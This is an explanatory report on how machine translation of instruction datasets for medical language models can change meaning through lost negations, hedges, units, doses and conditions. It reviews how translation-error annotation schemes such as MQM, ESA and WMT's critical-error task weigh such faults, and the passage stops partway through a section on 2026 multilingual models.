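# Meaning drift in machine-translated instruction data for safety-critical domains

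## How translated instruction data is made and where its meaning can change

Instruction data is a collection of requests paired with example answers. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to do what users ask. Most of the large collections are in English, so a team that wants a medical model for speakers of Swedish, Tetun or Zulu will often machine-translate an English collection and train on the result.

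Meaning drift is any change that translation makes to a text's claims, permissions, prohibitions or measurements. A little drift does no great damage in many subjects, but in medicine and other fields where someone may act on the answer, a lost "not" or a wrong unit can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one. The altered text is then used for training along with thousands of sound ones.

### Records, fine-tuning and the loss

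Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* that this goal is a poor match for following instructions. Developers narrow the mismatch by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

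Each record in an instruction dataset has an instruction and a response. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) made a medical dataset of this kind by translating English questions and answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. One record's instruction is "What leads to genitourinary syndrome of menopause (atrophic vaginitis)?" and its response attributes the syndrome to low production of estradiol, a sex hormone. Each record has four fields because the file includes the instruction and response in both English and Tetun.

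During fine-tuning the model takes in the instruction and predicts the response one token at a time. The loss is a number for how badly it predicted, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. Write p_i for the instruction of record i, and r_i,1, r_i,2 and so on for the tokens of its response. The usual loss, in the form that Chatterjee and colleagues give, is then

$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \log P\left(r_{i,j} \mid p_i,\, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i} |r_i|}$$

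Here P is the probability the model assigned to the token in the record, and |r_i| is the length of the response in tokens. A token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a token assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Dividing the sum by the total number of response tokens gives the average per token.

This formula doesn't measure whether a response is true. If the English had "may" and the translation has "will", the model lowers its loss by giving more probability to "will". The instruction appears only after the conditioning bar, as context. So if the response is mistranslated, the model learns to produce the mistranslation. If the instruction is mistranslated, the model learns to answer the altered question with a response meant for the original one, even if that response is correct.

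The convention of computing the training loss only on response tokens goes back at least to *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). It is still common, though perhaps not the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned 525 models with various weights on instruction and response tokens. Across 15 pairings of model and dataset, the response-only loss never gave the best average score. If a developer took their advice and gave instruction tokens some weight, translation errors in the instructions would become training targets too.

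### Why developers translate English data

The most obvious reason to translate instruction data is the cost of producing native data, which people write in the target language from the start. The best-known multilingual collection of native data, Aya, took volunteers around the world a year, and its training portion holds 3,854 Spanish examples, 3,944 Chinese and just 423 Russian, according to Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning or Just Bad Multilingual Evaluation…?* All three languages are widely spoken, yet MedAlpaca, an English project, offers more than 160,000 examples on medicine alone. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), a study of Basque, also justifies translation on the grounds that few native instruction datasets exist and writing equivalents by hand costs too much.

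Swedish has about 10 million speakers, but it made up only 0.15% of the documents Meta used to pretrain Llama 2, against 89.7% for English. Medical text is even scarcer. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that Swedish clinical notes are sensitive and hard to share. Hospitals in many countries also forbid staff to send patient data to outside AI services, so they want small models that run on their own machines, but small models lose the most performance outside English. There is also demand for health information in less widely spoken languages. Health questions make up 28% of what users ask Labadain Chat, a Tetun chatbot.

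Developers have responded by building sizeable datasets. The Tetun collection has 39,077 medical question–answer pairs. Molavi and colleagues translated 141,735 English exam questions into Swedish for training. The largest recent dataset is GlobMed, which has more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built it by translation and then used it to fine-tune their own models.

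*LuxInstruct* (2025) avoids translating responses by pairing native Luxembourgish responses with instructions in English, French or German. Given the training loss described above, it makes sense to protect the responses rather than the instructions, because every token the model learns to produce then comes from native text.

### From English source to tested model

The first step is choosing a source dataset, and any flaws in it carry over into the translation. Most of the Tetun pairs come from English flashcards for medical students, which the MedAlpaca developers had already turned into questions and answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so the English source is itself partly machine-written. Yang and colleagues reviewed their 49,147 source entries by hand before translating them and removed 3,222 (about 6.6%) as incomplete, irrelevant or badly organised.

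The next choice is whether to translate a record's fields separately or together. Chen and colleagues always translated instructions and responses separately. This keeps the fields tidy, but the response is translated without the question, and a short answer such as "Only if the fever returns" depends on its question for nearly all its meaning. The same term can also be translated differently in each field. In another Tetun record, about magnesium, the English phrase "very low" became "ki'ik tebes" in the question and "tun tebes" in the answer. That variation is probably harmless, but if a drug name varied in the same way, the question and answer would refer to different medicines. Some developers instead translate the parts together. The Swedish prompt, for example, covers a question and all its answer options at once.

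Developers translate the data with two kinds of tools. A dedicated neural system, such as Google Translate, DeepL or the Elia platform in the Basque study, does nothing but translate. A general language model translates when prompted, and the prompt can include a glossary, worked examples or rules. De Jesus and Nunes gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, ten sample translations and then had it check the spelling in its own output. GlobMed's developers gave their model entries from a medical dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs, then added two more passes for criticism and revision. The dictionary covers Chinese, French, Japanese and a few other well-resourced languages, but not Yoruba or Zulu, where a translator presumably needs the most help.

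Whether a language model translates better than a dedicated system depends on the model. In a study by Yang and colleagues, medical experts preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, to both Google Translate and DeepL. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) reports that small models run on local hardware scored lower than dedicated systems in every target language on chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation. The gap was 9.4 points for Swedish and 10.0 for Danish. On COMET, a learned score meant to track human judgements of quality, the difference for French and German was not significant. Neither score separates a missing "not" from other errors.

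Even a detailed prompt does not guarantee a faithful translation. Molavi and colleagues' prompt for their Swedish test questions lists negation, dose, frequency, severity, probability and condition among the details to preserve, and it forbids converting units. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, still changed "non-tender" to "tender" in one draft. Automatic checking led to edits in 1,063 of 10,363 drafts and left another 624 with an error that the checkers had confirmed but failed to fix. These figures are not an error rate, since a later review by a different model judged only 55% of the accepted findings to be real errors, and many of the edits concerned grammar or spelling.

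Some pipelines generate new responses instead of translating the originals. For the Swedish training data, two larger models wrote explanations for each translated question, and the developers kept those that reached the option in the answer key. This filter would tend to remove questions whose meaning had drifted enough to change the answer. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) used a similar method for Italian and Spanish in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, but their model saw the correct answer before it wrote its reasoning. Fewer than 5% of its attempts ended on the wrong option. This is much weaker evidence about the translations than the Swedish filter provides, because a model that already has the answer can justify it even when the question is mistranslated.

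Much of the filtering before training concerns form. *Kakugo* (2026), a project for low-resource languages, drops a translated conversation if it has less than 75% of the original's tokens or more than 25 times as many, or if the output is badly formatted. De Jesus and Nunes lost 820 flashcards to missing values and parsing errors. In the Swedish case, the translating model could flag translations whose wording might change the correct answer. It flagged 106 of the 141,735 training questions, and the developers removed these, along with one that had failed to translate. They did not give the rest the checks that the test questions received.

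People review very little of the translated text. Two health professionals rated 50 of the Tetun pairs, roughly one in 800. They gave the machine translations 4.18 out of 5 for medical accuracy, compared with 4.53 for a human translator's versions of the same texts. That average is reassuring about the typical record, but it is almost no help in judging how often rare, serious errors occur or how bad they are.

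The developers then fine-tune a model on the translated pairs. De Jesus and Nunes ran their models through the training pairs three times and kept whichever version had the lowest loss on a held-out 5% of the data. The held-out pairs came from the same translation run. If a mistranslation recurs wherever a certain term or construction occurs, it will also be in the held-out pairs, and reproducing it will lower a model's loss.

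The final test can have the same weakness. The developers of the Tetun models tested them on 325 questions based on the US medical licensing exam, which they had translated in the same way as the training data. Molavi and colleagues added two sets of exam questions written in Swedish and found that their gains held outside translated text. Chen and colleagues found that whether native training data gives better models than translated data depends on the test.

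### Five kinds of drift in one leaflet

An invented medicine makes the possible damage easier to see. Suppose that an English record contains this response:

> Take one 5 mg tablet twice daily if the pain continues. Do not exceed 20 mg in 24 hours unless your doctor tells you to. The tablets may cause drowsiness.

The table gives a plausible example of each of the five kinds of drift, translated back into English. The examples are illustrations and do not come from a real dataset.

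| Kind of drift | English source | Translation, put back into English | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Do not exceed 20 mg in 24 hours | Exceed 20 mg in 24 hours | A prohibition has become an order |
| Hedge | The tablets may cause drowsiness | The tablets will cause drowsiness | A possible effect has become a certain one |
| Unit | Do not exceed 20 mg | Do not exceed 20 g | The limit is 1,000 times higher, or 4,000 tablets |
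| Dose | One 5 mg tablet twice daily | One 5 mg tablet every two days | The patient gets a quarter of the intended amount |
| Condition | Do not exceed 20 mg in 24 hours unless your doctor tells you to | Do not exceed 20 mg in 24 hours if your doctor tells you so | The limit now binds only patients whose doctor has mentioned it |

Negation drift changes whether something is stated as true, or whether the reader is told to do it. It usually involves a negation cue, which is a word or affix such as "not", "never" or "un-". Hedge drift changes how certain or general a claim is, through words like "may" and "usually". Unit drift changes the unit but keeps the number, so a check that only compares digits will miss it. Dose drift changes how much a patient takes, how often or for how long. Condition drift keeps the instruction but changes when it applies, or to whom.

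These kinds of error can overlap. "Unless" means roughly "if not", so a translator that loses the negative makes both a negation error and a condition error. The kinds also differ in how easily a person would notice them. "Exceed 20 mg in 24 hours" is odd enough that most readers would stop, but they are less likely to notice a wrong "every two days", because it reads naturally and nothing else in the leaflet contradicts it.

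A length filter with a 75% threshold would catch none of these altered sentences. Deleting "not" from the 30-word English text leaves 29 words, about 97% of the original length. The training loss would not reveal the changes either, because each altered sentence is as good a training target as the original.

Researchers can measure how often such errors occur by comparing translations with their sources, without training a model. To measure how the errors affect a model, they need to train the same model separately on two versions of the data that differ only in the drift. In the Tetun results, Google's Gemma 4 12B rose from 55.2% to 60.9% on the translated exam after fine-tuning, so the data was useful on the whole, but a multiple-choice score cannot show whether the model also learned a wrong dose from one bad record.

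Chen and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model the form of its answers, while its knowledge comes from earlier training. If that is right, many translation faults may never reach the finished model. There is some reason to doubt this, at least where the same fault recurs across many records, because the loss function pushes the model towards the wrong word each time.

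## How translation errors are classified and weighed

To find out how often meaning drifts, researchers ask people to mark the errors in translations. The marking scheme determines what they can learn from the results. Most schemes are used to rank translation systems, and a scheme can do that well while hiding a rare, dangerous error among hundreds of harmless ones.

The main venue for such rankings is the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions called shared tasks. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and Error Span Annotation (ESA) as the de facto gold-standard schemes there. In 2021 the WMT organisers also tried a scheme limited to critical errors, which could lead a reader to harm or serious loss.

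### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

MQM began in an EU-funded project and dates from 2014. The annotator highlights the text of each error in the translation (the error span), then gives the error a category and a severity. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) divides the categories into seven broad dimensions. One of these, accuracy, covers how well the translation corresponds to its source and includes errors such as addition, omission and mistranslation. The full list of categories is very long, so most users pick a subset.

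A 2018 draft on the W3C page *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* defines each error type with an example. The example for mistranslation is medical: the source forbids doses above 200 mg, but the translation omits the "not". MQM therefore puts negation errors in the same category as wrongly translated nouns, so a count of mistranslations doesn't show how many were lost negations.

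Severity has four levels in the usual set-up:

- **Neutral** covers matters of preference and faults that are not the translator's.
- **Minor** errors have a limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is.
- **Major** errors seriously affect understanding or use, for instance through a significant change in meaning.
- **Critical** errors make the whole text unfit for its purpose or create a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

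The default multipliers for these levels are 0, 1, 5 and 25. Write n_ij for the number of errors of type i at severity j, s_j for the severity multiplier, and w_i for the weight given to that type of error. The penalty and the raw score are then

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} n_{ij}\, s_j\, w_i, \qquad \text{score} = 100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{number of words}}$$

If every weight w_i is 1, errors are weighed by severity alone. A client who cares more about accuracy than style, as a law firm might, can raise the weight for accuracy errors. The client also sets the pass mark. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, a text passes with up to 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, or a raw score of at least 99. They suggest that a buyer of legal translation might allow only 5 points, while 28 might be acceptable for technical help that users write for each other.

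Machine translation researchers mostly use a simplified version of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators annotate ten translations, some of them human, of each of WMT's 2020 English-to-German and Chinese-to-English test sets. They dropped the critical severity level, arguing that its definition often depends on context and that annotators of general text would find the line between major and critical errors too subjective. This argument is fair for news articles but less persuasive for a drug leaflet, where the context is known and the difference between an awkward instruction and a dangerous one is the main thing to measure.

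The weights are 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 0 for a neutral remark. A segment (a sentence or short paragraph) too garbled for annotators to identify individual errors gets 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of systems stable and telling the systems apart. They did not base the weight on how much harm an error could cause. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) still gives the standard formula as five times the number of major errors plus the number of minor errors.

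### What a dropped "not" costs

Suppose that two systems translate the same 1,000-word leaflet. System A's version is perfect except that "Do not exceed 20 mg in 24 hours" has become "Exceed 20 mg in 24 hours". System B's version keeps the warning, but in five places its wording is stiff or too formal. With the research weights, the penalties are

$$\text{A: } 1 \times 5 = 5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 5 \times 1 = 5$$

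Both leaflets score 99.5, and both pass comfortably if the limit is 10 points per 1,000 words. One more stiff phrase in B would lower its score below A's.

Bringing back the critical level helps only partly. The dropped "not" now adds 25 penalty points, so A's leaflet falls to 97.5 and fails. But if the same error occurs in an otherwise clean 5,000-word sample, the penalty is 5 points per 1,000 words and the text passes. Lommel and colleagues note that many organisations avoid this by failing any text with even one critical error. For medical text, such a rule matters more than the exact multiplier, because under it correct text elsewhere cannot offset the error.

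Averaging over a whole test set obscures even more. In the English–German results of Freitag and colleagues, the best machine system had an average penalty of 2.02 per segment and the next best had 2.25. At 5 points per major error, the best system could have dropped "not" from about 46 more segments in every 1,000 and still tied with the next best. A developer who chooses a translation system for a medical dataset by its average MQM score would learn very little about how it handles negation.

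Popov and colleagues think the split between major and minor errors is too coarse, and their own scheme, RATE, has five levels of severity. RATE does not solve the problem either, because its score adds up the severities. A critical error counts as 5 and the mildest error as 1, so five of the mildest errors still equal one critical error. When they convert their results into an MQM score, they merge the top two levels into "major".

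### Error Span Annotation

MQM is slow and needs trained experts, who are hard to find for many languages. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler scheme in *Error Span Annotation*. The annotator highlights each error and marks it as minor or major, without assigning a category, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. The score is the main result, and the highlighting is mostly meant to make the annotator look carefully before choosing it.

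Annotators highlight errors in the translation, but a lost negation leaves nothing to highlight, so ESA has a special tag for missing content. The annotator still has to notice that the negation is missing and remember to use the tag.

Because the final score is a judgement rather than a sum, an annotator can give a translation a very low score for a small error. In one of the paper's examples, the English mentions collards, kale and chard, but the German replaces collards with cabbages and chard with lard. The annotator gave it 17%. An annotator who understood the danger could also give a very low score to a translated dose warning that omitted the word "not".

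The guidance does not instruct them to, though. As Popov and colleagues summarise it, 33% means that some meaning is preserved and 66% that most is. A newer version, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), also ties scores to the amount of correction needed, placing a translation that needs only "light proofreading" between 65% and 80%. A conscientious annotator could score "Exceed 20 mg in 24 hours" at 20%, or at 70% because most of its meaning is in a sense intact and one word would repair it.

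ESA works well for ranking systems. Kocmi and colleagues tested it on English–German translations from WMT's 2023 competition, and it put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM annotation. Repeating MQM with new annotators produced the same rate of agreement.

The drawback of ESA is that annotators don't categorize the errors they mark. *In the Blind* (2026) examined the ESA human evaluation from WMT's 2026 competition and counted 561,481 error spans. Annotators had marked 49.1% of them as major, and the category field was empty for every span. Some of those major errors must be lost negations or wrong units, but nobody can say how many without rereading the sentences and classifying the errors.

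How carefully annotators look for errors may matter more than which scheme they use. WMT annotators typically spent a median of 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Popov and colleagues gave English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition to 13 professional translators and set no time pressure. The translators took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment and found 1.74 major errors in each, compared with 0.22 for the original WMT annotators. A separate group of in-house evaluators, who used ordinary ESA and did not need translation degrees, took about two and a half minutes and found 1.68. The true number of errors is unknown, so some of this difference may come from a stricter idea of what counts as major. Still, it would be unwise to treat a low error count from a quick annotation as proof that a translation is clean.

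Annotators also disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human MQM annotation on WMT's 2023 data. The overlap between the marked spans reached an F1 of at most 0.51, where 1 means that two rounds marked exactly the same text. Lommel and colleagues attribute such disagreement to language itself, which allows more than one reading, rather than to poor annotators. They recommend more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, for a stable quality rating. That makes sense for measuring average quality, but a sample of 200 would miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 sentences about four times in five.

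### The critical errors of WMT 2021

In 2021 WMT introduced a task to build automatic detectors for critical translation errors. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) defines a critical error as a change in meaning that misleads the reader and may have consequences for health, safety, reputation, religion, money or the law. Such errors can occur when the system mistranslates content, leaves it out or adds content that was not in the source.

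The professional translators who labelled the data worked from Specia's guidelines in *Critical error categories and examples*. They were to ignore clumsy style, bad grammar and small inaccuracies, and mark only errors in five categories. The examples in the table come from the guidelines, with the translations put back into English.

| Category | Critical | Not critical |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | "You're hurting the planet" becomes "may the planet kill you" | Profanity that was already in the source |
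| Health or safety | "Wash your hands" becomes "Shake hands" in a warning about the coronavirus | Risky travel advice that was already in the source |
| Named entities | "LG" becomes "Samsung" | A name that is partly wrong but still recognisable |
| Sentiment or negation | "Don't buy this product!" becomes "Do buy this product!" | "I never said this" becomes "I did not say this" |
| Numbers, dates, times and units | 20 kilometres becomes 20 miles | 0 Celsius becomes 32 Fahrenheit |

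A translated measurement is correct if it expresses the same quantity as the original, even if the digits differ. Translating 0 degrees Celsius as 32 degrees Fahrenheit is therefore correct, but translating 20 miles as 20 kilometres is an error, since 20 miles is about 32 kilometres. A program that only compares digits would wrongly flag the temperature and miss the error in the distance.

Changes to hedges are classified under sentiment or negation. Under the guidelines, an error in this category need not be a full negation, and changing "possibly" to "with certainty" counts. Changing "I would strongly recommend" to "I would recommend" does not count as critical. Specia does not say whether changing "may" to "will" or dropping "usually" counts, so the annotator has to decide which of the two examples the change is closer to.

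The safety rule applies only to risks that the translation adds. If an English record recommends a dangerous dose and the translation repeats it, there is no translation error, even if the record may be harmful as training data.

Specia and colleagues started from about 10,000 English comments by Wikipedia users. They translated the comments with ML50, a multilingual system from 2020, and three professional translators checked each translation. A sentence counted as critical if at least two of the three found a critical error in it, though not necessarily the same one. In the training portion of the data, which has roughly 7,000 to 8,000 sentences per language, the shares with a critical error were:

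- German: 28%
- Czech: 17%
- Chinese: 16%
- Japanese: 9%

These rates are high, but they are specific to the period and the material. Wikipedia comments are full of insults, slang, usernames and typing mistakes, to which Specia and colleagues attribute the large share of errors. Medical flashcards contain hardly any profanity but many numbers. It is also unclear whether Japanese translations were three times safer than German ones, because different people judged each language and the annotators' overall agreement was low. The competition also merged the five categories into a single yes-or-no label, so the published percentages do not show how many sentences had lost a negation or changed a unit.

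### Agreement that an error exists, and on what kind it is

The poor agreement led to a smaller follow-up. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, added two categories to the original five. "Deviation in instructions" covers instructions that no longer lead to the intended result. In one of their examples, "Can anyone help?" became "Can I help you?" in Arabic. Instructions that are wrong because of a negation error stay in the original negation category. "Other" covers any critical change in meaning that fits no other category.

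The study used 100 sentences picked by hand from the WMT data. Half had features that often cause translation errors, such as misspellings and odd punctuation, and offensive language was included deliberately. Google Translate, Bing and Systran translated the sentences into Chinese, Italian and Arabic, and three native-speaking translators per language labelled the results. Each annotator decided whether a translated sentence had a critical error and, if so, recorded the category of the first one.

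Al Sharou and Specia used kappa to measure agreement, where 0 means people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they agree completely. Average agreement on whether a critical error existed was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. Agreement on the error's category was lower, at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42 respectively. The two sets of figures use slightly different versions of kappa, so the size of the drop is approximate, but agreement fell in all three languages.

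Training seems to have helped. For Italian, the annotator who attended the training session and the one who asked for clarification had an agreement score of 0.91 on whether an error existed. Their agreement with the annotator who had only the written guidelines was lower, at 0.70 and 0.65. Annotators also disagreed for other reasons. Two of the Chinese annotators treated almost anything phrased as a command as an instruction, and their answers were so similar that Al Sharou and Specia suspected them of working together. Some annotators could not resist marking minor errors. Others read a fluent translation without checking it against the source, and would probably miss an incorrect "every two days".

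The agreement figures are very weak evidence of how well annotators agree on the errors that matter most in medicine, because the sample contained hardly any of them. Of the 900 labels (three languages, three annotators and 100 sentences), only 3 were for safety, 3 for sentiment or negation and 2 for numbers and units. No two annotators gave the negation label to the same translation. Toxicity made up nearly three-quarters of all critical labels, so the respectable kappa for whether an error exists mostly measures agreement about toxicity.

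The low counts do not show that such errors are rare in general. Few of the sentences contained numbers that could be mistranslated, and because annotators labelled only the first critical error in each sentence, an error involving an insult could keep a missing "not" later in the sentence from being counted. Medical text might produce errors like the one in a safety example where "gerd", an abbreviation for acid reflux disease, became "root disease" in the Chinese translation of a comment about teenagers with the condition.

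### Where the five kinds of drift belong

Researchers have drawn up a separate taxonomy for clinical text, but most figures on general translation come from the schemes above. Unit errors fit these schemes best, since MQM has a type called "unit conversion" and WMT's scheme names units explicitly. Dosing errors are harder to classify. Translating "twice daily" as "every two days" is an error of time, a risk to the reader and a faulty instruction, so two careful annotators could easily choose different labels.

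No scheme has a separate category for errors in conditions. The closest in MQM is "mistranslation of technical relationship", which covers passages that read plausibly but misstate how the parts of something technical are connected. In the WMT scheme, the translators who annotated errors could mark a changed condition under safety if it put the reader at risk, or perhaps under negation if "unless" had become "if". Otherwise they were supposed to leave it unmarked, because Specia and colleagues told them to ignore even critical errors outside the five categories. A study may therefore report no condition errors because it had no way to record them.

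| Kind of drift | MQM | ESA | WMT 2021 | Al Sharou and Specia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: "not" is lost | Mistranslation | Severity only | Sentiment or negation | Sentiment or negation |
| Hedge: "may" becomes "will" | No type of its own; usually mistranslation | Severity only | Sentiment or negation, if the annotator finds the change large enough | Sentiment or negation, on the same terms |
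| Unit: 20 mg becomes 20 g | Unit conversion | Severity only | Numbers and units | Numbers and units |
| Dose: "twice daily" becomes "every two days" | Number if a figure changes; otherwise mistranslation | Severity only | Numbers and units, or safety | Numbers and units, safety or instructions |
| Condition: "unless" becomes "if" | No type of its own; usually mistranslation | Severity only | No category of its own; safety or negation in some cases | No category of its own; instructions, safety, negation or "other" |

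## Negations that are dropped, reversed or misplaced

Most error counts lump lost negations together with other mistranslations, so a few research groups have studied negated sentences separately. Neural systems from 2018 to 2021 got the negation wrong in roughly 3% to 17% of these sentences, depending on the language. Recent language models do much better on short, plain sentences, but there are hardly any figures for long medical text or for languages with little training data.

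### Cue, event and scope

Linguists distinguish a negation's cue, event, scope and focus. The event is the action or state that the cue applies to most directly, the scope is everything whose meaning the negation affects, and the focus is the part it mainly targets. In "Do not stop the tablets suddenly", the cue is "not", the event is "stop", and the scope is "stop the tablets suddenly". The focus is "suddenly", because the patient may stop the tablets gradually.

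The simplest failure is omission, where the translation leaves out a negation word. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, cite a Turkish sentence telling people not to run for public office if they can't take criticism from voters. The best system at WMT in 2018 translated it as "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty". One of the two negations survived, so a program that only checks whether the translation contains a negation would have passed it.

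A reversal gives the sentence the opposite meaning. A Lithuanian lawyer wanted a court to overturn a verdict of not guilty, but in the translation the lawyer asked "for the conviction to be lifted", which implied that the defendant had been found guilty.

In a scope error, the translation keeps the negation but applies it to the wrong part of the sentence. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, quote a Chinese phrase about not meeting for a week that was translated as "no one could meet for a week". A similar error in medical text would turn "Not all patients need a second dose" into "No patients need a second dose".

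### Results from 2018 and 2019

Hossain and colleagues examined the systems entered in WMT's 2018 and 2019 news competitions, in 17 translation directions. Between 9.6% and 20% of the test sentences contained a negation, depending on the language, which is lower than the 23–29% the same group had found in online reviews and the 27–30% in conversations. A system could therefore handle negation badly without losing much of its average score.

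The table shows the best system's adjusted WMT rating for each of five languages translated into English. WMT's human raters score each translation from 0 to 100, and the organisers convert each score into standard deviations above or below that rater's average to correct for strict and lenient raters. The ratings are from 2018, except for Lithuanian, which is from 2019. The last column gives the share of negated sentences in which Hossain and colleagues found a glaring negation error.

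| Source language | Rating, all sentences | Rating, negated sentences | Share with a negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.045 | 0.014 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | 0.234 | 0.093 | 11.0% |
| Russian | 0.215 | 0.132 | 8.3% |
| German | 0.413 | 0.376 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | 0.153 | 0.223 | 2.7% |

Hossain and colleagues report that ratings for negated sentences drop by more than 60% in some languages, but a percentage means little on a scale where zero is the average. In percentage terms, Turkish lost 69% and German 9%, although the German rating fell by slightly more. English to Turkish is a clearer case of a sharp drop, from 0.277 to 0.094. For Finnish, Kazakh and Chinese, negated sentences scored better than the overall average.

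The error shares are more useful than the ratings, because a rating also reflects everything else in the sentence. Hossain and colleagues attribute the differences between languages largely to grammar. Turkish puts the negation inside the verb, as with the "ma" in "unutmadım" ("I have not forgotten"), while Finnish uses a separate negative verb, which is easier to spot. This explanation is plausible, but five languages are too few to establish it. All five shares are also for translation into English, so they do not measure how reliably a system produces the "ma" when a developer translates an English dataset into Turkish.

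Some of the errors may not be errors, because Hossain and colleagues compared each output with a human translation instead of the source. For example, they classed the output "The last judgment is not the reason" as having the wrong scope because the human version has "The reason is not the Last Judgment". The Finnish original has the same word order as the output, so the human translator may have departed further from it than the system did. The outputs rarely contradicted the human translations outright.

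### Deleted and inserted negations

Tang and colleagues looked more closely at two language pairs, English–German and English–Chinese. They began with contrastive pairs, each made up of a human translation and a copy in which they had deleted or inserted one negation cue. The model only assigns each version a probability given the source sentence, by adding up the log probabilities of its words. It passes if the human translation gets the higher probability. From English to Chinese, it passed 99.0% of the 3,062 pairs in which the copy had an extra negation, but only 92.1% of the 2,005 pairs in which the copy lacked one. It therefore failed about eight times as often when a negation had been deleted as when one had been inserted. In German, too, it failed more often on deletions.

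Part of this gap may come from the method. Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so a copy with one word fewer tends to score higher unless the researchers adjust for length. Contrastive pairs also show only which of two sentences a model scores higher, and the model might not have generated either one.

Tang and colleagues therefore also read the systems' own translations and sorted the negations into five outcomes:

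- **Correct:** the cue becomes a cue in the other language.
- **Rephrased:** the meaning survives without a cue.
- **Reordered:** the cue survives but negates the wrong part.
- **Incorrect:** the cue survives, but the event is wrong or the meaning is reversed.
- **Dropped:** the cue is missing from the translation.

Accuracy is the sum of the correct and rephrased shares.

| Direction | Correct | Rephrased | Reordered | Incorrect | Dropped | Accuracy |
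|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 92.8% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 95.7% |
| German to English | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| English to Chinese | 90.0% | 3.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 93.4% |
| Chinese to English | 80.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 91.7% |

Dropping the negation was the most common failure in every translation direction except German to English. Translations from English got 12 of 278 negations wrong in German and 29 of 437 wrong in Chinese.

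Mistranslated negations are harder for software to catch than dropped ones. In one case, "spare no expense" was translated into Chinese as roughly "not spend money to buy", which keeps the negation but means the opposite of the original.

### Why a model might drop a negation

Tang and colleagues suspect that negation errors come from the training data. They searched about 25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs for common negation words and found that 17.4% had one in only one of the two languages. Many of these pairs are good translations that rephrase the negation. But a model trained on many pairs with a "not" only in the Chinese may learn to leave it out of its English translations.

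The 17.4% figure is rough. When the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, 30 were in the wrong group. Their word list missed English prefixes such as the "un-" in "unknown" and counted the Chinese name for South Africa as a negation because it contains a character that can mean "not".

The explanation also fits the results less well than it first appears. Nearly all the mismatched pairs have a negation cue only in the Chinese. About 62% of the pairs with a Chinese cue have no English one, while only about 5% of the pairs with an English cue have no Chinese one. If mismatches were the main cause, the model should drop far more negations when translating from Chinese than into it, but it dropped 4.1% from Chinese and 3.7% into Chinese. Retraining a model without the mismatched pairs would be a more direct test.

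The researchers also tried to find where in the model the negation gets lost. These systems have an encoder, which processes the source text, and a decoder, which generates the translation. Attention weights control how much the decoder draws on each source word. Low weights on the negation cues that the decoder later dropped would have explained the omissions and given developers a warning sign.

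The attention weight on a negation cue was a poor predictor of whether the cue was dropped. Weights on correctly translated cues ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, which covered most of the weights on dropped cues too, and the correlation between weight and outcome was at most 0.23. A second measure, which traces attention through all the layers of the model, suggested that most of the information about the cue had reached the decoder whether or not the cue appeared in the translation. The decoder seems to have received the negation but failed to use it, and the reason is still unclear.

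### Multilingual language models in 2026

Developers now often translate with general language models, which seem to lose far fewer negations. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open models (three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two Qwen models from Alibaba and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

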